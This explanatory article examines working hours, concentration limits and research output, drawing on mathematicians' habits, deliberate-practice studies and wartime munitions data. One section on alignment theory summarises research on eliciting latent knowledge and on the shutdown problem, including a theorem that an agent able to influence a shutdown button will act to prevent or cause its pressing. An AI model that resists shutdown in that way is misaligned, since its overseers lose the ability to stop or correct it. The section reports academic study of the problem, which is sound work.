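# Working hours, parallel projects and output in abstract theoretical research

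## What do hours, projects and output mean in theoretical research?

Theoretical research proceeds mainly by reasoning, definition and proof. Mathematics is the purest case, and parts of physics, computer science and economics work the same way. Theorists need little equipment, so they mainly have to manage their own time. There is plenty of advice on how many hours a day to think, when to leave a problem alone, and whether to work on one problem or several at once. Much of it uses the words "hours", "project" and "output" loosely. An hour of email differs from an hour spent on a proof, and a theorist can have a good year without finishing a paper.

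### What theorists do

*How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* (Xu, 2022) says that a theorist follows the same cycle as an experimenter: look at data, form a hunch, state a hypothesis and try to break it. The theorist's data are thought experiments, small worked examples and computations. Mark Xu thinks that many people wrongly picture theory as sitting in a room until a brilliant insight arrives, and that this picture puts people off. He worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation in Berkeley, and drew most of the account from conversations with its founder, Paul Christiano.

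In algorithm design, Xu splits the loop into four activities: deciding what should happen in realistic cases, carrying those decisions over to cases simple enough to work through by hand, finding a general rule that gets the simple cases right, and looking for a case where the rule fails. Xu commonly spends a day or two on one activity and would start to worry after about three days without moving to another.

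The loop looks different over years, as in a storyline by the mathematician Terence Tao that Xu quotes. Someone who wants to solve a major problem begins with a toy version. A method works on the toy version but fails on the full problem. It also works on a few more toy versions because they all share some property. The mathematician conjectures that every case has the property, then discovers counterexamples. The simplest counterexample resembles a problem in another field, whose methods need long adaptation before they help. After many such rounds, the problem reduces to one key conjecture, somebody settles a special case of it with a new method, and the rest follows quickly. The steps depend on one another, since nobody knows that a second method is necessary until the counterexample turns up. Some of those years are therefore serial time, meaning calendar time that extra people do not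 shorten.

Xu also holds that over days and weeks a theorist should be able to point to concrete examples or algorithms as "units of progress". A commenter on Xu's post objected that Darwin spent five years on the Beagle without any such target. After noticing that species change, Darwin needed about another year and a half to work out how. A few months in, he had one clear insight, that breeders change animals by choosing which ones reproduce. The commenter can find no obvious steps in the year or so after that, when Darwin was reading, writing, talking to breeders and keeping his confusion in mind. Then Darwin read Malthus and soon afterwards, in a carriage, realized that nature could do the choosing.

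The example is limited because Darwin worked from observation as much as from argument, and Xu had offered the advice for one type of research. Darwin also eventually succeeded. A theorist who is permanently stuck looks much as he did during that year, but people rarely write up those cases. Still, the example is a fair warning against using weekly progress as a general test. Another commenter asked whether "days or weeks" was also the right scale for research in computational complexity, or for other alignment research.

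### Alignment theory

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing models, while alignment theory relies mainly on reasoning, definition and proof. ARC has a reputation for being unusually theoretical even among AI safety organisations, according to a visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). Christiano, who returned in 2026 to run ARC, describes its work as a backup plan in *Returning to ARC*. He estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and about a 10 percent chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time.

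In the Alignment Research Center (ARC) post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano illustrates one research problem with a diamond in a vault. Cameras film the vault, and an AI system is excellent at predicting what they will show over the next hour. It predicts that the diamond will appear on the screen, which could happen because the diamond stays where it is or because a thief has tampered with the cameras. The system's internal workings may well distinguish these two futures even though its prediction does not. Getting that information out is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC published its first report on ELK in December 2021, according to the LessWrong page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

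Xu gives a toy version of the problem. Let *d* mean "the diamond is there", and let *h₁* and *h₂* mean "someone has hacked camera 1" and "someone has hacked camera 2". Camera 1 shows a diamond if *d* or *h₁* is true, and camera 2 shows one if *d* or *h₂* is true. The theorist wants a method that reports *d*. A method that reports "both cameras show a diamond" fails, because a thief could have hacked both. Suppose instead that a single hack, *h*, controls both cameras. Each camera then shows a diamond if *d* or *h* is true, so *d* and *h* play exactly the same part in the formulas, and no method that uses only the formulas can tell a safe diamond from a hack. The theorist must next find out whether the problem is hopeless or the real vault has some structure that the toy version lacks. This work is not enough for a paper, but it is the kind of progress Xu means.

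ARC's plan for the full problem is to explain, from the network's own workings, why it ordinarily predicts a diamond on the screen, and then to check whether the same explanation holds in a new case. In 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation", and the search for one took up about a third of its research. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) continued this line of thought in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They took a simple kind of neural network with random, untrained weights and estimated its average output over random inputs. The usual method is sampling, which runs many inputs through the network and averages the results. They instead started from a statistical description of the inputs (means, covariances and higher-order terms) and worked out how each layer changes it, without running any inputs. For networks of fixed depth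 and width *n*, they proved that this method reaches a given small error about *n* times faster than sampling. In tests at width 256, it beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The advantage grows for rare events, which are the main interest for alignment because a catastrophic failure may be too rare to appear in any sample. A random network is very different from a trained language model, however. The basic technique had already appeared in an appendix to a 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues.

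The other problem is how to build an agent that lets people switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) treats Elliott Thornley's 2024 version as a leading one. The task in that version is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved from six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning that an agent able to influence the button will reliably act to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will press the button itself.

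Thorstad does not challenge five of the theorem's assumptions but closely examines the sixth, that the agent cares only about what follows and not about whether it has interfered with the button. Some natural ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion deny this assumption. Thorstad also thinks that people move too quickly from "the agent prefers to keep running" to "the agent will resist a request to stop". A dog might prefer to eat something nasty it has found on a walk but drop it when told to, because its preference can be different once it is given a request. Thornley's output is a definition and a theorem, while Thorstad's is largely an objection to what people conclude from the theorem. Both advance the problem, but neither would add to a count of solved problems.

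Some people in the field would not accept mathematical results of this sort as progress on the main problem. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tsvibt writes, after about a decade of working on those problems, that the most important ones tend to be "illegible", which makes it harder to get funding, positions and collaborators. tsvibt also writes that people who keep to nice mathematical questions are searching where it is easiest to look. If that is right, alignment theory has no agreed measure of success.

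### Three kinds of hours

Working hours are all the time a person spends on the job, including teaching, meetings, correspondence and administration. Hours at the workplace are easier for an employer to see, but they include lunch breaks and leave out work done at home. Concentrated hours are the working hours spent on a hard problem without distraction, close to what the writer Cal Newport calls "deep work".

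Working hours, research hours and hours of concentrated work can differ widely. Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023), in *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, surveyed 4,357 professors at roughly 150 research-intensive American universities, who expected to work about 50 hours a week. In a survey of almost the same size, reported in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022), professors expected to spend about 20 hours a week on research, 7 on raising money and 24 on everything else. These figures are forecasts from the roughly 3 percent of professors who answered. The 20 hours are not all concentrated work, since research includes reading, writing up and talking to co-authors.

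Diaries give more detail about far fewer people. *Time Distribution of Faculty Workload at Boise State University* reports 166 days of data from thirty faculty members, whom student assistants interviewed on alternating days for two weeks in April 2013 about what they did and where. The faculty members averaged 61 hours a week, Inside Higher Ed reported, with 17 percent of that time spent in meetings and 13 percent on email. Some of the work took place off campus and at weekends, so a count of hours at the workplace would have missed it. The anthropologist John Ziker, who described the study, said he did not know how well it represented other universities.

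The claimed four-hour daily limit on hard thinking applies only to concentrated hours, so a person can believe in it and still work a 50-hour week.

### Counting output and projects

Output is what the work yields, and studies measure it by papers, citations, solved problems or, outside research, physical goods. All of these measures suit theory badly. Counting papers works poorly because articles in mathematics typically represent considerable advances and take much longer to appear than in other sciences, according to *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2015) by the American Mathematical Society (AMS). The AMS reports that 70 percent of the 40 mathematicians who won Sloan Fellowships for young researchers in 2005–2006 had averaged two or fewer articles a year over the preceding five years, as had half of the 22 who won Guggenheim Fellowships between 2002 and 2006.

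The AMS concludes that the quality of publications matters more than the rate. Its figures show that prize committees do not require many papers, but they include no comparison with mathematicians who won no prizes, so the rate could still matter.

Theorists publish so few papers that it is hard to measure how working habits affect output. If someone publishes two papers a year, a new routine that raised their output by a tenth would add only one paper in five years, and luck or a slow referee could easily hide it. A paper that appears this year may also reflect hours worked three years ago, and citations take longer still. Theorists themselves often rely on judgment. For example, a post on the Alignment Research Center website describes 2025 as the year of fastest "conceptual and theoretical progress" its author had seen since 2022, which may well be true but is hard for an outsider to check.

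Productivity comparisons also depend on whether output is divided by years or by research hours. Myers and colleagues found that professors who publish more per year are not always more productive per hour of research, because some of them have more hours for research. A theorist with a heavy teaching load can have low annual output despite producing a lot per research hour.

Parallel projects are two or more research problems that a person keeps open over the same weeks or months. A theorist who moves between three toy versions of the diamond problem has one project, and has a second if they are also looking for a way round Thornley's theorem. It can be unclear whether work belongs to one project or two, as when a counterexample in Tao's storyline leads into another field. Xu recommends exploring several next steps side by side before going deep on any of them, but this advice is about working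 within a problem and doesn't address how many problems to have.

### Average and marginal output

Suppose that a theorist works five concentrated hours in a day and that we could measure the output of each. The numbers are invented.

| Hour | Output of that hour | Total so far | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.83 |
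| 5 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.70 |

Marginal output is the extra output from one more hour. The average in the last column falls from the third hour on, but this is not a reason to stop after two hours, because the total keeps rising and even the fifth hour adds 0.2. The fifth hour lowers total output over the two days only if it reduces the next day's output by more than 0.2. If the theorist wakes up tired and the next day's first hour yields 0.7 instead of 1, the loss is 0.3, and the theorist would have produced more by stopping after four hours.

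So "output per hour falls" and "more hours reduce output" are different claims, and the second needs much stronger evidence. If the theorist has to answer email anyway, the fifth hour, worth 0.2, is a good time to do it.

### Why hard workers are a poor guide

Researchers who publish a lot work longer hours on average. *The European research elite* (Kwiek, 2015) used surveys of 17,211 academics in 11 countries to compare roughly the top tenth of publishers with the other academics who did research. The top group worked an average of 6.2 hours more a week, with a gap of 2.2 hours in Italy and 10.2 in Germany. An average academic who added 6.2 hours would not necessarily join them, because the two groups may have differed from the start (a selection effect). Able people may work more because they get more from each hour. Strong motivation can both lengthen the day and improve the choice of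 problems. Senior academics have had time to gain co-authors and students, who add to their output, and committee duties, which add to their hours. Output also increases hours, because a well-received paper leads to grants and invitations that bring more work. Myers and colleagues claim no causal effects from their own survey. Measuring the effect of an extra hour would require observing the same people over weeks whose length varied for reasons unrelated to how their research was going.

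## Is four hours a day the limit for hard thinking?

Many successful mathematicians and writers say they do about four hours of concentrated work a day, and several think more would be useless. No experiment has shown that four hours is a limit. Most people who repeat the figure got it, directly or indirectly, from Cal Newport's book *Deep Work*, and the research behind the book is about violin practice, typing lessons and reaction times.

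### What mathematicians report

The best-known statement of this limit comes from the English mathematician G. H. Hardy, who told the novelist C. P. Snow that a mathematician can do at most about four hours of creative work a day. Hardy read the cricket scores over a slow breakfast, did mathematics from nine to one and spent the afternoon walking or playing tennis, according to Nautilus' *Darwin Was a Slacker and You Should Be Too* (2017).

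Henri Poincaré, the leading French mathematician of the previous generation, also kept to four hours a day. The psychiatrist Édouard Toulouse, who studied him in the 1890s for a work on genius, noted that he did his hardest thinking between ten and noon and again between five and seven. According to a biography quoted on Newport's blog, Poincaré found that working longer seldom achieved anything. This is better evidence of a limit than his timetable, because it concerns what happened after four hours. But Poincaré also had other work as a professor at the Sorbonne and an inspector of mines. One reader of the blog guessed that he was thinking about mathematics for the other twenty hours too, and Poincaré's own account of how his discoveries came to him lends this some support.

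Hardy's collaborator J. E. Littlewood also recommends four hours a day, or at most five, in his 1967 essay "The Mathematician's Art of Work" (reprinted in *Littlewood's Miscellany*, 1986). He and Hardy worked together for 35 years and wrote about a hundred papers together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two strangers.

Living mathematicians give similar or lower figures. June Huh, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, does about three hours of focused work a day, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Dropped Out to Become a Poet* (2022). He may spend that time on a mathematical problem, preparing a lecture or making doctor's appointments for his sons. For a few months in 2019 he spent it rereading Marcus Aurelius and Hermann Hesse, and did no mathematics. A count of focused hours also leaves out the thinking he did as a doctoral student, when he had cut out almost everything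 but mathematics and his mind returned to his problems whenever it was idle.

When Carr (2009), in *An Interview with Terence Tao*, asked Tao how many hours a day he spends on mathematics, Tao answered that it varies tremendously. He usually can't keep up the concentration that an open problem needs for more than an hour or two at a time, but this doesn't settle how many such sessions fit in a day. Tao also believes that beyond some point, extra work reduces the total done in the long run, through fatigue, lost motivation and neglected chores, though he doesn't say where that point lies. In the same passage, which Hasnain (2021) reposted in *Work hard*, he recommends arranging a few good hours over cramming in many poor ones.

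Sara Billey, another mathematician, advises doctoral students to do twenty highly focused hours of research a week, which is also four hours a day over five days. Billey offers this as a target, whereas Hardy's four hours were a maximum.

Nautilus also lists many scientists and novelists who worked short days, some for reasons unrelated to the limits of thought. Charles Darwin worked for three periods of about ninety minutes a day, but he was ill for years and recorded the time he lost to illness. Anthony Trollope wrote from 5:30 until 8 in the morning because he then had to leave for his job at the post office. The article argues that such people achieved so much because of their leisure, but it lists nobody who took as much leisure and achieved little.

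### Littlewood's rules

Littlewood gives the most detailed advice. He suggests four or five hours of research on days without teaching, with a break about every hour, perhaps for a walk. He says people who skip the breaks slow down without noticing. He counts preparing lectures more or less as research, and for teaching days he warns only against doing too much research. He advises people to "work all out or rest completely", because a tired person can easily spend a day intending to work without either working or resting.

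He also recommends taking off one afternoon and the whole of the next day, on the same days every week. That leaves five and a half days, or 22 to 27 hours of research and lecture preparation. American professors expect to spend about 20 hours a week on research of every kind, so many of them would run out of time before they reached the limit.

Littlewood also prescribes an unbroken holiday of "exactly 21 days" at the start of each university vacation. He says that nineteen days are not enough, even after fairly mild fatigue. He treats anxiety dreams, in which a person struggles all night with a pseudo-problem and wakes up unrefreshed, as the surest symptom of overwork. Another symptom, in his own case, was painful feet. A masseuse told him that the cause was mental overwork. He laughed at her but later decided that she was right.

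His evidence came mostly from watching himself. He used to work seven days a week, then tried taking Sundays off and noticed that ideas tended to come on Mondays. He decided to celebrate each decent idea by taking the rest of that day off, and ideas then began to come on Tuesdays too, though he may not have meant this entirely seriously. He reports no count of results for his working hours, but he did keep one of his success at a difficult form of the card game patience, which he played for about ten years. His results sank every year towards the end of March, except in a year when he had spent the winter term skiing in Switzerland.

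Littlewood could also have been wrong about the value of a fifth hour, because he had earlier misjudged for years which hours were his best. When he was young, Cambridge mathematicians did their main work at night, from 9:30 until two or later, and the work seemed to go well and easily. After Littlewood had a severe concussion in 1918, the neurologist Henry Head told him to work only in the mornings. Within a month or two he found that mornings were far better for him, and he came to regard the good nights as an illusion.

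Mathematicians also disagree about how to use the tired hours. Tao uses his worst days for errands, email and proofreading. Littlewood warns against correcting proofs when tired, because a change that a fresh mind makes in one attempt takes a tired mind several.

### People who work longer

Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics and published about a thousand papers, says in his autobiography that he worked 60 to 80 hours a week. He doesn't explain what he counted as work, and he spent much of his time on administration and university politics. He also says he had usually finished most of his day's work by ten in the morning, when one of his collaborators was just starting. Despite his long weeks, Simon may have done no more concentrated work than Hardy.

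Paul Erdős is harder to reconcile with a four-hour limit. His biographer Paul Hoffman describes him doing mathematics nineteen hours a day through the last decades of his life, helped by coffee and amphetamines. Erdős spent much of that time talking to his hundreds of co-authors, and nobody recorded how much of it was concentrated work, but it is hard to believe that he stopped at four hours. Littlewood thought that people should take stimulants only in a crisis, and recognised that they would have trouble judging what counts as one.

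Lynette Bye, who coaches people who want to do as much good as they can with their careers, says in *How Long Can People Usefully Work?* that she knows a number of people who regularly do 8 to 12 hours of focused work a day. Most of them are chronically stressed about their work, and she can't tell whether the long hours cause the stress or the reverse. The productive people she has interviewed more commonly report three to five hours on their main priority, followed by several hours of easier work.

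Almost anyone can do more than four hours of hard thinking a day for a few days. The old Mathematical Tripos, the Cambridge examination for which Littlewood trained, at one stage consisted of four days of papers, with up to ten hours a day. So a four-hour limit is plausible only for work kept up over weeks or months, which is the form of the claim in the research Newport relied on.

### From *Deep Work* to the Berlin violinists

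Newport writes in *Deep Work* that a novice can manage about an hour of intense concentration a day, and an expert up to four but rarely more. His source is *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993), by Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, which is also behind the popular rule that expertise takes 10,000 hours. By deliberate practice, they mean activity designed specifically to improve performance, such as a violinist working on a weakness in their bowing. It takes effort and isn't much fun. They argue that people can sustain it for only a limited time each day and must do no more than they can recover from by the next day, or at least within the week, though this amount can slowly rise with training.

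"The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance" (1993) drew its main evidence from thirty violin students in West Berlin. Their professors said ten had the potential for careers as international soloists. Ten more were good students in the same department, and the other ten were training to be music teachers. Each student kept a diary for a week, dividing every day into quarter-hours.

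The soloists and the good violinists practised alone for an average of 3.5 hours a day, weekends included, and the future teachers for 1.3. A typical session lasted 80 minutes in every group. The stronger players practised more because they had more sessions, about 19 or 20 a week compared with 7, and they preferred to practise before lunch. They also slept longer than the future teachers, 8.6 hours a day compared with 7.8, and took more naps.

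These figures fit a limit of about four hours, but they don't establish one. The students chose to do 3.5 hours, and Ericsson and colleagues did not ask anyone to try five. A student might stop because of a sore shoulder or an upcoming rehearsal.

Solitary practice was also only part of the violinists' hard work. They spent about 50 hours a week on music in total. On a scale of effort from 0 to 10, they rated practising alone 8.0, taking lessons 8.6 and performing solo 9.8. A student who practised for three and a half hours and then had a lesson and an orchestra rehearsal had done well over four hours of effortful work that day.

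The diaries also give a reason to doubt mathematicians' reports of their own hours. Before the diary week, the two stronger groups estimated that they practised alone for 29.8 hours in a typical week, but their diaries showed 24.3. If eminent mathematicians overestimate by the same proportion, someone who reports four hours of mathematics a day does a little over three.

### The references behind the figure

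Besides the violinists, Ericsson and colleagues cite, in one paragraph, studies of training that lasted from one to eight hours a day. They report essentially no benefit from going beyond four hours and reduced benefit from going beyond two. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a blogger who checks the references in influential books and papers, went through this paragraph sentence by sentence in *Epistemic Spot Check* (2019) and found very little in it about thinking.

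One of the cited laboratory studies had people memorise strings of digits, another tested the reaction times of three people, and a third had eight participants search for and identify targets as fast as they could. An experiment on recalling facts found that more than four repetitions a day had little effect, but that figure counts repetitions, not hours. Van Nostrand concluded that the paper gives no reason to believe that 3.5 hours is the correct daily amount, let alone that good work is limited to four hours a day.

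Ericsson and colleagues cite two old textbooks for the four-hour claim. Van Nostrand could not check one of them, A. T. Welford's *Fundamentals of Skill* (1968), because the citation gives no page number. Bye later tracked down the book and found a passage on the length of training sessions. In it, Welford asks whether learning has limits that operate over hours or days, in addition to the obvious ones over seconds and minutes. He writes that common experience suggests it may, but that nobody seems to have posed the question scientifically. This passage gives no evidence for a four-hour limit, though other parts of the book may.

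The best of the cited experiments is about British postmen who were learning to type. Alan Baddeley and D. J. A. Longman trained four groups of them, in sessions of one or two hours, once or twice a day. Ericsson and colleagues cite it as a sign that the effective amount of practice may be closer to one hour a day. Bye gives the figures for the two extreme groups:

| Training per day | Hours needed to learn the keyboard | Days needed |
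|---|---|---|
| One session of one hour | 34.9 | 35 |
| Two sessions of two hours | 49.7 | 12 |

The postmen who trained for one hour a day learned more per hour, but those who trained for four hours finished in about a third as many days, so the extra three hours a day still helped a lot. Four hours a day would have suited an employer who needed typists quickly. However, the four-hour group did worst in later tests of retention, which matters to anyone learning a skill for life.

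Research on spaced learning generally finds that people remember more from the same number of hours when the hours are spread over more days. In one meta-analysis that Bye cites, the average gain was about 15 percent. A theorist who has to learn a new field should probably do a little every day. It is less clear that the finding applies to searching for a proof, where the aim is to produce something once rather than remember it.

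Apart from training, Ericsson and colleagues offer two conflicting pieces of evidence about intellectual work. Early in the twentieth century, psychologists tried to show that mental performance declines with fatigue by having people do mental multiplication for 12 hours a day, several days running. These attempts were "remarkably unsuccessful", though the participants came to hate the task so much that continuing for more than four days would have been very difficult. However, multiplication follows known steps, and a person could perhaps go on doing it accurately long after losing the ability to have a new idea.

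The other evidence is the habits of famous novelists, who tend to write for four hours in the morning and rest for the remainder of the day. Ericsson and colleagues call this the best data on sustained intellectual activity, since well-off authors can choose their own hours and want to produce as much as they can. The argument is reasonable, and Hardy was in much the same position. But it means that, for thinking, the scientific source for the four-hour limit relies on the same kind of testimony as everyone else.

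### A second group of violinists

In *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (2019), Brooke Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the violin study in Cleveland, Ohio, with 39 students in three groups of 13. They registered their hypotheses and methods before they looked at the data. They also tightened the procedure by not telling the interviewers which group a student belonged to or the students what the study was for.

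| Group | Solo practice by age 18, Ericsson and colleagues (hours) | Solo practice by age 18, Macnamara and Maitra (hours) | Current solo practice, Macnamara and Maitra (hours a week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 | 22.7 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 | 30.7 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 | 9.6 |

In Berlin, the better the group, the more its members had practised. In Cleveland, the best violinists had practised no more than the good ones by age 18, and by their own estimates they now practised about eight hours a week less. Both groups had practised much more than the least accomplished students. With 13 people in a group, these averages are imprecise.

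Macnamara and Maitra tested whether total lifetime practice explains who becomes the best, so their result does not refute the four-hour limit, as people sometimes suggest. They did not vary anyone's hours or look for a point at which practice stops helping. The good violinists averaged about 4.4 hours a day, and the highest estimate in the group was 6.5. Even after allowing for the usual overestimate, some of these students were practising for more than four hours every day. They weren't the best players, as believers in the limit would predict, but that would also happen if the most talented students needed less practice. Ericsson later recommended that researchers measure the quality of practice as well as its length.

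### What kind of limit?

The training experiments provide evidence that returns fall as people practise one skill for longer within a single day. A limit of around four hours a day on one hard problem is plausible, mainly because so many people who could choose their own hours have ended up working about that long. There is much less evidence for a daily limit on all thinking.

The one comparison of four hours with a much longer day comes from an army telegraphy course, which Van Nostrand found in the other textbook that Ericsson and colleagues cite. Students who practised telegraphy for four hours a day and spent the rest of the day on other subjects learned at least as much telegraphy as students who practised it for seven. According to Bye, the four-hour students also trained for three more weeks, which could explain part of their success. Still, four hours of telegraphy had not used up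 their ability to learn, since they went on to learn other things the same day. Bye tentatively advises spending between one and four hours a day on one topic and then moving to another.

People who describe their own limits disagree about whether other kinds of work count toward them. Paul Graham, a programmer and startup investor, can do about five hours a day of the harder kinds of writing or programming. When he was running a startup, he could work all the time, at least for the three years it lasted, so his limit seems to apply to only one kind of work. Huh's three hours cover anything that takes effort, even a phone call to the doctor. Tao is closer to Huh, since a lecture or even a deep conversation tires him so much that he can't do advanced mathematics for several hours. If most theorists are like Huh and Tao, three hours of teaching in the morning use up most of the day's capacity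 for research, even if the afternoon is free. If they are like Graham, they can still do some research in the afternoon.

Two experiments in Paris are more relevant to the question because they lasted about a working day. In 2016 Bastien Blain, Guillaume Hollard and Mathias Pessiglione had volunteers spend more than six hours on difficult exercises in working memory and task switching, on easy versions of them, or at leisure. At intervals the volunteers chose between some money immediately and a larger amount later. Only those doing the difficult exercises became more inclined to take the immediate money as the day went on. Brain scans linked the change to reduced activity in part of the lateral prefrontal cortex, which both the exercises and the choices use.

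In 2022 Antonius Wiehler, Pessiglione and colleagues ran a similar day-long experiment, using a scan that measures brain chemistry. By the end, people who had done the harder exercises had more glutamate in the same region than those who had done the easier ones. Glutamate carries signals between nerve cells and can be harmful when too much builds up. The group doing the harder exercises had also shifted towards rewards that came sooner or took less effort.

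Neither experiment was designed to find the hour at which good thinking stops, and neither involved anything like research. But they do suggest one way a limit could work. A tired person may still be able to think but be less willing to make the effort. The volunteers who multiplied for 12 hours had somebody to keep them working. A theorist alone in an office has to keep choosing between the proof and email, and email becomes more tempting after a morning of hard work. If this is right, company or a deadline should extend the working day, which might partly explain Erdős's long hours, since he had hundreds of co-authors. This explanation is speculative, but it could be tested.

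Graham thinks people can find their own limit only by crossing it. Bye tried to find hers by writing for one hour a day for two days, then four hours a day for two days, then eight hours a day for two days, and counting the words she wrote in each hour. The design is easy to copy, but the eight-hour days come last, when the writer may already be tired from the others. Two days are also too short to reveal the slow exhaustion that worried Ericsson and colleagues. Theorists can't measure their work in words, so they would need to count something else, perhaps worked examples or failed proof attempts. They would also need to keep to each schedule for several weeks, because it may take days to find the flaw in an idea that looked good in the fifth hour.

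## Do longer working hours produce more output?

This question is easier to answer for munitions workers than for mathematicians, because output such as shells is easy to count. When the First World War broke out, the British government suspended its limits on hours in factories making war material, and men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. In September 1915 the Ministry of Munitions set up a committee on munitions workers' health, and the committee's investigators collected figures on hours and output from the factories' wage records. Pencavel analysed these figures with modern statistical methods in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014).

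### The munitions workers

Most of the evidence comes from one large factory in the Midlands, which the physiologist H. M. Vernon followed for about a year. There are 122 weekly observations, each giving the average hours and the output of one of four groups: about 100 women turning fuse bodies on lathes, 40 women milling screw threads, 56 men sizing fuse bodies and 15 youths boring caps. Weekly hours of actual work, which exclude meals, absences, interruptions and setting up, ranged from 24 to 72.5 and averaged 51.

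The figures have some unusual merits. Most of the workers earned piece rates, so the factories carefully counted what they made. Before the war, British pieceworkers often held their output down because they feared employers would cut the rate, but a 1915 law banned holding output down. The workers also didn't know that anyone would study them.

Pencavel fitted a straight line to the weeks below 49 hours and joined it smoothly to a curve for the longer weeks. If *H* is weekly hours and *A* is output at 49 hours, the result is:

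- up to 49 hours: output = *A* + 126(*H* − 49)
- above 49 hours: output = *A* + 126(*H* − 49) − 4.53(*H* − 49)²

Output here is an index number, so the 126 means little by itself. The first line has no squared term, so each extra hour up to 49 adds the same amount. Above 49 hours, an extra hour adds 126 − 9.07(*H* − 49), which falls to zero at about 63 hours, where total output peaks. The table gives the same result in terms of "ordinary" hours, meaning hours below 49.

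| Hours a week | What one more hour adds, compared with an ordinary hour | Total gain over a 49-hour week, in ordinary hours of output |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 100% | 0 |
| 52 | 78% | 2.7 |
| 56 | 50% | 5.2 |
| 60 | 21% | 6.6 |
| 63 | about 0 | 7.0 |
| 70 | −51% | 5.1 |

Lengthening the week from 49 to 63 hours added about as much output as seven ordinary hours, and a 70-hour week produced no more than a 56-hour one. A manager who looked only at average output per hour would have had trouble noticing, because at 63 hours a week it was only about a tenth below its best, even though the last hour added nothing.

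The 49-hour threshold is uncertain. Pencavel chose it partly because many countries adopted a 48-hour week soon after the war, though it also fitted the data better than the alternatives he tried. Two simpler curves with no threshold show output peaking at 64 and 67 hours. Few of the observed weeks were longer than that, and he concludes more cautiously that output is not very sensitive to hours above 60 a week.

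The hours varied with the army's demand for shells, and also with holidays, illness and shortages of material, rather than being set by experiment. Workers who fell ill from long weeks stayed at home and dropped out of the figures, so the curve may understate the harm from long hours. People may also have ignored their tiredness because of the war.

### A day off

The committee was especially critical of Sunday work, and Pencavel's results support that criticism. Comparing weeks with the same number of hours, he found that output was about ten percent lower when people had worked on Sunday. After he separated out this effect, output peaked at 68 hours a week rather than 63, so some of the output apparently lost to long hours was lost because workers had no day off.

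Pencavel compares a week of six eight-hour days with a week of seven ten-hour days, and puts the output of the 48-hour week 1.4 percent higher. This seems to be a slip in the 2014 version of his paper. The figure results from taking the Sunday penalty from one regression and the hours curve from another, which already contains part of the penalty, so some of the loss is counted twice. If both come from the same regression, the 70-hour week produces about a tenth more than the 48-hour week. That is about as much as a 53-hour week with Sunday off, which is 17 hours shorter.

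A smaller set of figures also suggests that the rest day matters. The investigator Ethel Osborne recorded the average hours and output of 43 women who cut the ends off rough shell forgings, reputedly the hardest job in shell-making. The larger forgings weighed about 140 pounds. The women worked between 25 and 63 hours a week, and at least a quarter of them worked 58 or more, but all had one day off. Their output rose roughly in proportion to their hours over the whole range. However, this compares different women, and the strongest may have worked the longest weeks.

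Osborne also counted shells hour by hour through shifts with ten and a half hours of work. In the more flexible of Pencavel's fitted curves, hourly output rose for the first four to six hours and then declined. In one of these curves, the women made about a quarter fewer shells in the last hour than in the best hour. That still added to the day's total, so a shorter shift would have meant fewer shells that day.

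### Call agents

Munitions workers in 1916 did heavy, repetitive work for longer hours than most people would accept now. In *Working Hours and Productivity*, Collewet and Sauermann (2017) studied a job that involves more talking and thinking, using data on 332 call centre agents at a Dutch mobile phone company from 2008 to the start of 2010. The agents answered customers' questions and complaints, and the average call took a little over five minutes.

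Collewet and Sauermann's study has a better source of variation in hours than the wartime records. A planning department set each agent's hours from forecasts of how many customers would call, so an agent's hours varied from day to day for reasons that had little to do with how well they were working. This let the researchers compare the same person on long and short days. They also allowed for the time of day, the day of the week, the agent's team and the general tendency to improve with experience.

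Collewet and Sauermann found that one percent more working time led call-centre agents to handle about 0.9 percent more calls. An agent who went from four hours of calls to eight would handle about 87 percent more calls instead of twice as many. They looked for a threshold at which the effect changed and did not find one. The slowdown was greater among agents in their first year, either because inexperienced people tire faster or because those who tire fast soon leave.

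The quality of the work rose slightly with hours. On longer days, a smaller share of customers called back within a week, and agents needed fewer outgoing calls to finish a case. The agents may have been trading speed for care, in which case some of the slowdown attributed to fatigue was not a loss.

The result depends heavily on which hours are counted. Collewet and Sauermann counted only time spent handling calls, which averaged 4.6 hours in a day of about six hours at the workplace. When they instead counted all time at the workplace, including breaks and training, the slowdown disappeared. They argue that this measure hides fatigue because breaks let people recover. But part of the slowdown, which was small, could come from how they measured working time. They multiplied the number of calls by their average length, so on a day with idle time between calls, a run of difficult calls would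 both lengthen the measured hours and make the agent look slow.

Most of these agents worked part-time, averaging 17.7 hours of calls a week, so the study doesn't show what happens at 50 or 60 hours. It did not find that a long day slowed agents down on later days. But Collewet and Sauermann cite *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016), which found that long hours reduced munitions workers' productivity in later weeks and attributes the loss to a lack of time to recover. Tao's belief that overwork lowers total output in the long run also concerns a delayed loss, which someone counting only today's results would miss.

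### Chief executives

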